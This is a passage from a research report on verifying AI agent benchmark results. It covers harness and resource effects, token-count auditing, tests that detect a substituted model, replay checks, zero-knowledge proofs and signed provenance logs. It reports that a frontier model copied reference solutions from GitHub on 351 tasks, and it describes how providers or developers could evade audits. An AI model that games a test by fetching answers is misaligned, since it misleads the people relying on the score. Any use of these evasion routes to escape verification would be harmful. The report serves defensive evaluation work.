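In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. They conclude that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are comparable. But the experiment's design makes that result likely, because they picked models that were close together on a public ranking and built the minimal harness without some of the full harness's functions.

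*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects with existing harnesses. It tested three open models in mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode on 642 tasks. The best and worst harness were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Most of the remainder was variation between runs. The harness may have made more difference for Inkling, the weakest of the three models, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for improvement.

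Small tests can produce larger gaps. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial on τ-bench, a customer service test, in which changing one harness option moved GPT-4o's score by 27 percentage points. The trial had 15 tasks, so the gap was four tasks, and chance accounted for about two of those.

A harness can change the amount of computing far more than the score. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 points across harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Dan and colleagues found at most a twofold difference for Kimi K3 and almost none for GLM-5.3, though they did not test Goose.

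Part of the fortyfold gap probably comes from how each harness counted tokens. Vats and Golev took the counts from the harnesses, and Goose reported only a total, without a breakdown. For the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, that total averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that normally has to send its instructions and the conversation so far with every turn. Comparing the efficiency of two agents therefore requires knowing what each harness counted. These experiments also changed the whole harness, so they do not show how much a larger token budget alone would raise a score.

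### Memory, time and network access

In Anthropic's tests, changing the memory and processor limits moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, the memory limit determines which reasonable approaches succeed. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data science software, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with the standard library, which works under a tight or a loose limit.

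The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Giving the agent five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. If a similar gain carried over to the example above, it could account for most of GLM-5.1's 2-point lead. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the settings are documented and matched. It also asks benchmark designers to publish both the guaranteed allowance for each task and the limit at which the system stops the container. Its own tests originally used one number for both, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a run.

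Time limits matter most for models that reason at length. After the 82% result, Anthropic retested Claude Mythos Preview with a four-hour limit, about four times the original, and it scored 92.1%. That run also included corrections then being prepared for version 2.1 of the benchmark. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), version 2.1 changed 28 tasks, some of which had failed because of mismatched resources, so the extra time may explain only part of the 10-point gain. In Dan and colleagues' main tests, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs reached the 50-minute limit, but 65 of those passed with the work completed by then. More time for the other 13 could have raised its score by at most 2 points.

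Network access had a larger effect in the same project. While revising the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 114 out of 731 tasks, or almost 16 percentage points.

### Checking how much computing a run used

An evaluator that runs the agent's container can directly measure elapsed time, memory and processor use inside it. The Terminal-Bench team does its own runs for the version 2.1 leaderboard, and a team member verifies the results. For version 4.0, Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists the total tokens and cost of each run. Readers have to trust the team, which received grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers for the version 4.0 runs.

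Version 2.0 accepted results from outside submitters. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), they had to make five attempts per task and could not change the limits on time, processor, memory or storage. The public submission logs include token counts and running times, but readers have to trust that the submitters' logs are accurate.

Neither arrangement covers what happens on the model's side of an API. The evaluator knows how long an answer took, including waiting time, but not how many chips worked on it or for how long. Token counts usually come from the provider. An evaluator can recount the visible text with the program that splits text into tokens, if it is available, but most major providers hide the model's full reasoning and still charge for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows a response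 billed at 2,950 tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning and only 326 could be checked by the customer. The paper proposes estimating the length of the hidden reasoning, which might expose an implausible count but cannot confirm an exact one.

The provider's bill adds little evidence, because it is the provider's own token count multiplied by a price. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a provider could also instruct the model to reason longer than necessary, which would inflate even an accurate count. This research is about overcharging, but a developer that wants its agent to look efficient has a motive to report too few tokens, and customers are unlikely to complain about a bill that is too low. When a developer tests its own model on its own machines, there may be no outside bill.

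*CoIn* (2025) describes a way to check hidden tokens without revealing them all. The provider computes a fingerprint of each token and combines the fingerprints into a hash tree, in which one short hash at the top depends on every entry below it. An auditor then inspects a small sample of the entries. A second test looks for filler by checking whether the hidden reasoning is relevant to the answer. The tree makes it hard for the provider to bill for tokens that do not exist. But it cannot by itself reveal omitted tokens, so it would not catch a developer that left tokens out to understate its computing.

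The most complete published design is TokenProv, by Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*. It covers agents whose calls pass from a harness through a broker, which chooses where to send them, to the provider that runs the model. It works as follows:

1. The user signs an authorization that sets out the permitted models, the number of calls and the budget.
2. At each handoff, both the sender and the receiver sign a record of the call.
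3. The provider signs a receipt with separate counts for input, stored text that it reused, reasoning and output.
4. An auditor matches each call that the provider accepted to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill.

The signature on a receipt shows who made the count, but the count could still be false, so TokenProv requires further evidence. The provider can run the counting program in an enclave, in which case the auditor relies on the chip maker and the measured program. Any part of the model's computation outside the enclave needs a separate proof. Alternatively, the provider can commit to the details of the computation when it issues the receipt and produce a mathematical proof later if an auditor asks.

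In tests with five models, the version with signed receipts ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of normal throughput and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. Proofs add more overhead when the provider produces them immediately. In a separate test with eight calls and proofs of limited scope, the protocol took 1.2 seconds that way and 8.65 milliseconds when the provider postponed the proofs. The auditor rejected all 1,600 manipulated submissions that Du and colleagues tried, even though all had valid signatures.

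The guarantee covers only calls for which someone submits a record. If a broker drops a receipt, the provider can still hand its copy of the signed handoff to the auditor. But when a developer runs its own evaluation, it may control the harness, the broker and the provider, and could then leave out a call altogether. An outside evaluator that runs the harness would close part of this gap, because it would have its own list of calls. TokenProv is a prototype for billing, and Du and colleagues did not use it in an evaluation. Of the methods described here, only metering by the evaluator, combined with the provider's token counts, has documented use in published evaluations.

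None of these methods measures chip time. An attestation report could include chip time only if the measured program supplied it. A meter built into the chip could avoid relying on the program, but the evaluator would then have to trust the chip maker. The meter would also need to match each piece of work to an evaluation run, because a provider's chips usually serve many customers at once.

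## Checking which model ran by statistical tests, replay and mathematical proof

An evaluator that reaches a model through an API cannot see which model answers. Researchers have developed three ways to check this without protected hardware. Tests on the answers alone take little computation and give statistical evidence. Replay checks run the declared model again on the recorded inputs and compare the outputs, which can detect much smaller changes. Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider prove mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its private inputs. They give the strongest guarantee but take the most computation.

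Most of this research is about providers that secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. A developer that wants a better score might instead pay more to run a stronger model than the one it names. Some of the methods are weaker against such a developer.

### Tests on the answers alone

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the main existing tests against a provider that wants to avoid detection. Such a provider might serve a quantized copy of the model, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. It might use the copy for only some requests, or recognize test questions and answer those with the original model.

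One test uses a classifier, a program that learns to recognize a model from its writing. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four open models and tested them on another 1,000 from each. The classifiers correctly told an original from its quantized copy between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same approach told different models apart about 98% of the time.

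Asking the model for its name did not help either. Models usually gave their family and maker but rarely their correct size or precision, and they usually followed a hidden instruction to pose as Llama.

Model equality testing compares a batch of answers from the API with a batch from a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether they differ more than chance would explain. Cai and colleagues used 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. With smaller models, the test detected a quantized copy less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the quantized copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same rate at which the test falsely flags an honest provider.

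Benchmark scores were too similar to reveal that a quantized copy had replaced the original model. Llama-3-70B solved 88.4% of a set of school mathematics problems and its quantized copy solved 87.5%, with a standard deviation of almost 2 points for each. Failing to detect a quantized copy may therefore do little harm to someone who only wants to know the score, but substituting a different model could change the score much more.

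Different models are easier to detect, and some commercial services appear to substitute them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They identified 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three services. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends set questions and compares the answers with a database of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At two services, for example, the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

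In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little financial reason to make that switch, so some of the matches may be wrong. On six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. If LLMmap's error rates were the same on the live services, it would raise fewer than one false alarm per 24 endpoints on average.

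An evaluator can identify a model correctly by its fingerprint and still publish a wrong score. LLMmap identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services, yet the model answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through those services and 83.8% through Google's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not determine the cause from outside the services.

Newer tests need only very short answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that collects single-token answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the API. The test calculates the average distance between the two sets of answer frequencies and accepts the provider's claim if that distance is below a threshold.

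*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that tell the model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colors. Even when told to choose at random, models pick some options more often than others, and these preferences differ from model to model. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted source, then 50 from the suspect API. For each prompt, a chi-squared test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large between the two sets of answers if both sources behave identically.

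The tester then combines the p-values *p*₁ to *p*_*J* from the *J* prompts:

*T* = (1/*J*) × Σ tan[π(1/2 − *p*_*j*)]

A large *T* is evidence of a different model. One revealing prompt is enough to make *T* large, even if the others do not distinguish between the two models. For example, if four prompts each give *p* = 0.5 and a fifth gives *p* = 0.0001, *T* is about 637, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.0005.

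Miao and colleagues tried substituting each of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, for each of the others, making 240 substitutions. Even the hardest to detect, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, gave an average p-value of about 0.005. For the four models they examined more closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and collecting the reference answers cost at most 96 cents per model.

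The 16 models did not include quantized copies, which Cai and colleagues found to be the hardest substitutes to detect. A changed system prompt or sampling setting can also cause an alarm when the model is correct, and the test cannot tell these causes apart. A provider that recognizes the five prompts can answer them with the right model and use another for everything else.

For an evaluator, finding a trusted reference is harder than paying for the test. When a developer submits an unreleased model, the model is available only through the developer's API. After the release, the evaluator can test whether the public model behaves like the one it evaluated. Meta's downloadable weights for Maverick could have served as the reference for such a test.

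### Why a model can give different outputs on the same input

A replay check is complicated because a model can give different outputs for the same input. Models normally choose each token at random from several likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token.

Outputs can vary even at temperature zero because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down twice. But it calculates 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010, because it rounds 1,008 up. Graphics processors keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order of their additions depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling.

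When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen3 model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same input at temperature zero. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to several commercial APIs and to their own copies of two open models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

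In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) measured how closely models reproduce their own earlier outputs, as part of a larger scheme of certificates and signed records for agents. Zhou repeatedly sent the same prompts to nine models from seven providers at temperature zero and made 15,120 comparisons between outputs, using CharMatch, the share of character positions at which two outputs agree. Average matches between a model's own outputs ranged from 0.169 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-4.1 at 0.617. Outputs from different models averaged 0.114.

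CharMatch exaggerates differences in wording because one extra word near the beginning shifts every later character out of position. Zhou reports 5,400 calls, but ten repetitions of 100 prompts on nine models would require 9,000.

### How much a series of passed checks proves

Zhou also gives a formula for the largest share of outputs that could still be wrong after a provider has passed every check. As with spot checks of logs for cheating, *n* randomly chosen outputs all pass with probability (1 − ε)^*n* when a fraction ε of the provider's outputs would fail. If that probability is smaller than α, the evaluator can rule out that value of ε. This leaves

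ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of checks, all of them passed, and α is the risk of error that the evaluator accepts. With α = 0.05, which corresponds to 95% confidence, 100 passed checks leave at most about 2.95% undetected divergence, and 1,000 leave about 0.30%. Zhou uses a stricter α of 0.01 in the examples, so 100 passed checks leave 4.5%.

The formula assumes that the evaluator samples the checks independently and that the provider cannot predict them. A provider that knows which calls the evaluator will check can use the declared model for those and another model for the rest. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the calls after the run, when the outputs are on record. Even then, 2.95% of a 10,000-call run is 295 calls, and a developer might use a stronger model for those calls at the most difficult steps.

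The bound covers only differences large enough to fail the check. Honest outputs vary so much in prose that Zhou sets the pass mark for prose at a CharMatch of 0.10. The average between different models is higher, at 0.114, so another model's prose might often pass, though that average covers all task types and the figure for prose alone may be different. Zhou recommends flagging an output if any of four similarity measures is too low.

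Replay did detect deliberate changes to a model. Zhou trained hidden behaviors into three open models and compared the altered versions with the originals at temperature zero. With as few as 10 prompts, this comparison detected the altered models about 99% of the time.

A replay check also needs a trusted copy of the declared model. If the evaluator repeats the calls through the developer's API, a developer that uses the same substitute model both times will pass. Zhou acknowledges that the verifier needs access to the same model version, which for a proprietary model usually requires the provider's cooperation.

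### Comparing outputs token by token

Much of the noise in whole-text comparisons arises because one changed token can alter everything after it. Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, avoids this by checking each token separately:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, a number that determines all the random choices.
2. The provider generates an answer.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the complete answer into a trusted copy of the model.
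4. At each position, the verifier works out which token its own copy would have chosen after the provider's text up to that point.
5. The verifier measures how far the provider's token falls short of that choice and averages the result over many tokens.

The shortfall at one position is

δ = (ℓ[*v*] + *T* · *g*[*v*]) − (ℓ[*c*] + *T* · *g*[*c*])

where *v* is the verifier's token, *c* is the provider's, ℓ is the score the model gives to a token, *g* is the random number that the seed assigns to it and *T* is the temperature. If both chose the same token, δ is zero. Rounding can change the choice only between tokens with nearly equal totals, so it produces small values of δ, while a different model often produces large ones.

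Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, with about a million output tokens for each of nine configurations. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR distinguished a copy with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. The check takes little compute, because a model can process an existing text three to five times as fast as it can generate one.

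The method works best when the verifier has the same hardware and software as the provider. For the largest of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences between chips hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The verifier also needs the weights, the seed and the exact procedure for choosing tokens. Checks at temperature zero need no seed, but a provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and a worse one at every other temperature.

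A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs no shared seed. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations, which can reveal 4-bit weights after two tokens. The record shows only that the declared model could have processed the text, which may have come from elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider would save nothing, because it would have to run the declared model anyway to produce a valid record. But a developer that wants a higher score could still have a stronger model write the answer, then run the declared model over it to produce the record. Token-DiFR would detect this wherever the stronger model chose tokens that the declared model would not have chosen with the agreed seed.

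### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier does not need the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a hash of the weights combined with a random number. The commitment does not reveal the weights, but the provider cannot later switch to different weights without changing it. When the model answers a prompt *x* with *y*, the provider produces a proof that some set of weights *w* both matches the commitment and gives *f*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where *f* is the model's published sequence of calculations.

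The verifier checks the proof and learns that the committed weights produced this answer to this prompt. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) explains that the provider can prove this while keeping its weights private. The proof does not show that the commitment belongs to the announced model. To show that, the developer would have to use the same commitment for the public model, so that anyone could compare the two.

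Proving a calculation takes far longer than performing it. A proof system works with whole numbers, so the provider has to translate every step of the model into whole-number additions and multiplications. Steps that don't translate easily take a lot of computation to prove. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B.

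noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports a faster result from a preprint by Xie, Lu and colleagues, who give 150 seconds per token on one processor core for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take almost 42 hours. The preprint does not describe the machine, so the figure is hard to compare with others.

Several projects reduce the computation needed by proving less at once. *NANOZK* divides the model into layers and produces a proof of constant size for each. According to noze, proving one of its attention steps, in which the model relates tokens to one another, takes 0.9 seconds at a width of 16 and 184 seconds at a width of 256. Current language models have widths of 4,096 or more. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) calls zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models and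 proposes checks that need less computation, building on methods for running a model on private data.

In August 2026 the company Attestable announced that it had made such proofs practical and had raised $20 million. Its technical post, which noze examined, reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single Nvidia H100. The proofs are between 4.35 and 7.92 MiB, and a verifier can check one in less than a second. The post does not give the proving time separately or name the proof system, so outsiders cannot yet examine the system's security.

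The post also lists two temporary limits. The context window is 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B normally supports, and an agent that works for hours and rereads its earlier steps can easily exceed that. The system also rounds the numbers in the model's matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers, so the proof applies to the rounded model, which might score slightly differently from the one customers use.

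### Proving only a sample

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a provider supplies proofs only for the answers an auditor selects. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches to each answer a commitment to a short log of the model's token choices. The auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic and reveals which ones it wants to audit only after receiving the answers. For each of these, the provider proves how far the scores in its log are from those of the committed model.

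In tests on four models, logging reduced the provider's throughput by at most 1%, but processing an audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference. The prototype ran the reference calculation in an Intel TDX enclave instead of using zero-knowledge proofs, so it still depended on protected hardware. A purely mathematical version would be slower.

Auditing one request answered by a much smaller substitute model had at least a 42% chance of detecting the substitution. For a quantized copy, the chance was as low as 1.3%. If a provider substitutes a model on 10% of requests, about 70 audits give a 95% chance of detecting the smaller model at least once, while the quantized copy takes about 2,300.

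A proof can also cover much less than the model's calculation. Zhou describes a zero-knowledge proof that two outputs are similar enough to pass a replay check. The proof takes 0.17 seconds for outputs of about 1,000 characters. But it does not show that the declared model produced the second output, so the auditor has to trust whoever ran the replay.

### Cost, access and remaining ways to cheat

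| Method | Cost | What the evaluator needs | What a dishonest provider could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on answers (Miao and colleagues) | Less than 5 cents per audit | API access and a trusted source of the same model | Recognize the test prompts, or use a substitute for a few requests |
| Token-level replay (Karvonen and colleagues) | One extra reading of each checked text | The weights, the seed and the token-choosing procedure | Substitute on so few calls that a sample may miss them |
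| Zero-knowledge proof | 150 seconds per token on one core for an 8-billion-parameter model; Attestable reports 53 tokens per second on an H100 | The provider's cooperation and a commitment to the weights | Commit to a different model from the one it names |

Only the answer tests work on a proprietary model without the provider's help. Replay is better for an open model, since the evaluator can download the weights and detect even quantized copies. A developer could also run replay checks on its own proprietary model, but readers would have to trust the developer's report.

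The cost figures also depend on what kind of cheating the evaluator expects. Guo and colleagues exclude providers that would spend more to serve a different model. They also assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating less often would save too little money. A developer could raise a benchmark score with far fewer substitutions by choosing the right tasks, so the evaluator would need more audits to detect them.

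None of these methods checks the agent's tools. If the search tool secretly returns stored answers, as in the earlier example of an altered harness, those answers become part of the model's input. A replay from the recorded input therefore still gives the same output, and a zero-knowledge proof is still valid.

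## Signed provenance records for models, tools and runs

A provenance record is a signed statement of where a model, tool or result came from and what happened to it since. Unlike checks on a model's output, it can cover an agent's tools. For example, a developer could sign a record of an evaluation run that lists the model's hash, the harness version, the tools and the score.

Anyone could then confirm that the developer made this statement and that nobody has altered it since. But the signature would be just as valid if the developer had run a different model. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues write in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* that entering a signed statement in a public log "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", meaning the party that signed it.

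A signed record can be useful even if it is false, because the developer cannot later deny having signed it. Many test reports lack even that accountability. Morrison's *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* describes how companies send health regulators their test results as PDFs, many containing screenshots. Model cards, in which developers describe a model's training and test results, have a similar weakness. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls a model card a disclosure rather than a verifiable credential, because it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes.

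A record is better evidence if the signer has nothing to gain from the score and does not depend on the developer for the facts.

### Records for models, software and machines

Most standards for provenance records come from software security, where people usually worry that an attacker will insert malicious code into a product before it reaches users.

| Standard | What the record covers | Original purpose |
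|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) | The files that make up a model | AI |
| SLSA | How someone built a piece of software | Software |
| in-toto | Who carried out each step of a process, and on what | Software |
| RATS | What a machine has loaded | Computers and devices in general |
| SCITT | Which signed statements exist, and in what order a log received them | Software, with other uses allowed |

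OMS comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, with contributions from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies (OpenSSF, 2025). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing program hashes every file in the model and lists each hash beside the file's path in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest, and anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and compare them with those in the manifest.

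The signer can use an ordinary key pair, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model. The certificate names the developer or the training system, and a public log stores it with the signature. A company that watches the log can then notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name.

This is the only one of the five that companies already use widely for AI models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and the security firm HiddenLayer, which contributed to OMS, says that Google's model site Kaggle is adopting it too. Sigstore's signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labeled "alpha".

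An OMS signature identifies a set of files but does not show which files produced the answers in a test. An evaluator running an open model can check the signature before loading the weights, but one using an API has no files to hash. The developer could publish a signed hash of its secret weights, and an attestation report containing the same hash would then connect the evaluation run to the released model. OMS does not yet record how a developer made a model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes signed provenance statements as an aim for later releases.

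SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers software such as the harness. Its build record lists the source code, the exact version, the system that built it and the settings. Build level 1 requires only that this record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it, and level 3 also requires that service to have strong protection against tampering. The current version, 1.2, adds a Source track, whose upper levels cover the code's history and technical controls on changes to it.

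With an SLSA level 3 record, a reader can trace the harness back to public source code and look for any line that reads stored answers. A reproducible build gives the same link without requiring trust in the build service, but SLSA also works when repeated builds of the same software differ slightly.

SLSA recommends the in-toto format for these records, and OMS signatures use it too. An in-toto statement contains a claim about something and identifies that thing by its hash. Several statements can describe a whole process. In an evaluation, the supplier of the tasks, the operator of the agent and the grader could each sign the hashes of what they received and what they passed on. If the operator's hash for the transcripts differed from the grader's, someone would have changed the transcripts in between. This check would miss changes the operator made before signing, because the two hashes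 would still match.

In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Sharif notes that two other formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, describe a model's origins without any such check. Both are commonly used to list software components. Sharif adds that no production system signs each model output to tie it to a specific version of the model.

The IETF's RATS working group produced the attestation architecture in RFC 9334. A verifier needs to know which measurement to expect, and in May 2026 a format for publishing expected values was in its last round of comments within the group, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*. A format for the verifier's verdict was still a draft. The IESG, which approves IETF standards, has accepted a way to report individual measured components, including data in a file system. A machine could use it to report the hash of a weights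 file, though the standard is not specific to AI. An individual has also proposed a version of these reports for AI agents, but IETF (2026) lists it only as work in progress that expires in August 2026.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list to which anyone with permission can add entries but from which nobody can silently remove or change them. SCITT, another IETF working group, published its architecture as a proposed standard in June 2026. For an evaluation report, it would work as follows:

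1. The developer signs the report.
2. The operator of the log checks the signature and applies its published rules for admission.
3. The operator adds the report to the log, or only a hash of it if the report is confidential or very large.
4. The operator returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the entry is in the log.

A reader can check the receipt without contacting the log. One common type of log arranges its entries in a hash tree, so a receipt needs only about log₂ *n* hashes for a log of *n* entries. Birkholz and colleagues give an example with eight entries and a proof of three hashes. For a log with a million entries, the proof would need 20.

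The log keeps a developer from quietly replacing a report or showing different versions to different readers, but it cannot reveal reports the developer never submitted. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers may register only some of their statements, and advise readers to accept only statements that have a receipt from a log they trust.

This advice alone would not reveal a developer's unsuccessful runs, but registration in advance could help. Suppose readers accepted only registered runs and expected a result for each of them. The developer could still test 27 variants privately and register only the best. But the registered run would be a new attempt, so its score would reflect any real advantage of that variant without the luck that had favored it in the private tests. Readers would also need evidence in the log that the run took place after registration, for example because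 the evaluator released the tasks only then. Otherwise the developer could register a run it had already finished.

IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists a September 2026 draft on evaluation criteria set before a run. It is one of 39 related documents, 15 of which have "agent" in their titles. Nearly all are proposals by individuals, and one of the 15 is a notice that its author has abandoned the proposal. The working group has published only the general architecture.

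The agent drafts differ in what the log is meant to establish. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs a record of each important action and an independent custodian keeps the log. The custodian can prove that the operator has not changed the records, but their content still comes from the operator. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow) proposes a separate receipt for the action, because existing attestation can show that a system was trustworthy at one moment without showing that it performed a claimed action. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) defines a format for records of an agent's conversations. Its February draft also accepted unsigned records, for use during development.

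### Zhou's certificates for agents

Zhou, who also derived the formula for passed checks, combines several of these ideas into a single system for agents. It has three requirements:

- Capability integrity: a certificate covers the agent's model and every tool it can use. Any change makes the certificate invalid until a person or organization approves a new one.
- Behavioral verifiability: someone else can check that the agent ran its declared model, whether by an enclave, a replay or a zero-knowledge proof.
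- Interaction auditability: every exchange between agents, or between an agent and a person, leaves a record that exposes later tampering.

Zhou argues that an enclave satisfies only the second, because an agent inside one could still acquire new tools unnoticed. But a measured harness that reports a hash of everything it loads would reveal a new tool.

For capability integrity, the certificate contains a hash of the agent's tool list:

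*H* = SHA-256(canonical({(*s*_*i*, *v*_*i*, *h*_*i*, *P*_*i*)}))

For each tool *i*, *s* is its identifier, *v* its version, *h* the hash of its code and *P* its permissions. The canonical function puts the entries into a fixed order and format, so the same set of tools always gives the same hash. The list excludes the agent's conversations and memories, so ordinary use does not change *H*.

Zhou's main example is an agent with two tools, one for generating code and one for testing it:

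1. An organization approves the agent. It hashes the two entries and signs a certificate containing the result.
2. The agent later installs a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its key is the same, and its certificate has not expired.
3. The agent asks for access to a protected resource. The verifier first checks the chain of signatures on the certificate, and this check passes.
4. The verifier then hashes the current tool list, which has three entries. The hash differs from the one in the certificate, so the verifier refuses access.

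Systems that check only the agent's identity would stop checking after step 3 and let the agent continue. In an evaluation, the mismatch would show that the run did not use the declared tools, which matters because the browser might have given the agent access to published solutions.

Step 4 works only if the verifier receives the true list. Zhou's prototype sends tool calls through a proxy, a program that checks each call before it reaches the tool. The proxy can block a call to an unlisted browser, but it cannot detect a call that bypasses it. A developer that controls the whole machine could give the verifier the old list and run the browser outside the proxy.

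The agent may not need a new tool. If it already has a command line and network access, it can download a web page with an ordinary command, without changing *H*. Zhou calls such tools "semantically unbounded", because knowing that an agent can run code is not enough to know what code it will run. Every agent on Terminal-Bench has a command line, so for those runs a tool list is little help in determining what the agent could do, and network restrictions matter more.

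For a closed tool, whose owner keeps the code secret, *h* is a hash of only the public description (the name, version and request format), so the owner can change how the tool works without changing the hash. Zhou suggests that replay would catch a change that affects the agent's behavior. But replay cannot expose a search tool that secretly returns stored answers, and neither would calling the tool again if it returned the same answers.

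Frequent tool updates create pressure to loosen the check. An agent with ten tools that each change weekly would need about 520 new certificates a year. Zhou considers this manageable but also allows entries that accept a range of versions, such as any version 2 of a search tool. Such an entry cannot specify the hash of the tool's code in advance, so it would accept an altered tool within that range.

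### The ledger and its costs

The third requirement is a ledger. Each entry names the sender and the receiver and records the model's version, the random seed, and hashes of both parties' certificates, the input, the output, the tool list and the previous entry. If someone changes entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. Because the ledger stores only hashes of the content, outsiders can see who communicated with whom but not what they wrote. In an investigation, the parties produce the original text and the investigator checks it against the hashes.

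The sender and the receiver both sign each entry. A dishonest agent cannot claim that it received a different input, because it cannot forge the sender's signature. This protection fails if one party holds both keys. A developer testing its own agent may run the agent, the tools and the ledger, and could then sign an invented exchange for both sides.

Zhou's prototype also relies on a trusted operator not to omit or reorder entries. If an entry is missing, nobody can trace the later results back to their origin. Zhou suggests a transparency log or several independent operators as alternatives, but did not build either.

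Checking a certificate takes little computing time. The basic version takes about 97 microseconds, which corresponds to a chain of three signatures at 33 microseconds each. A more private version lets an agent prove that its certificate is valid and its tool list unchanged without revealing the tools. It takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long. The private version suits companies that want to hide their methods from one another, but a reader can't tell whether the agent had a browser unless the developer reveals at least that part of the list.

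In a working system of five agents, the checks and ledger entries together added about 10 milliseconds to a run of roughly 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. Most of that time was spent writing to the ledger. The figure does not include replaying the model's answers, which can take as much computation as the original run.

### Tests by the designers

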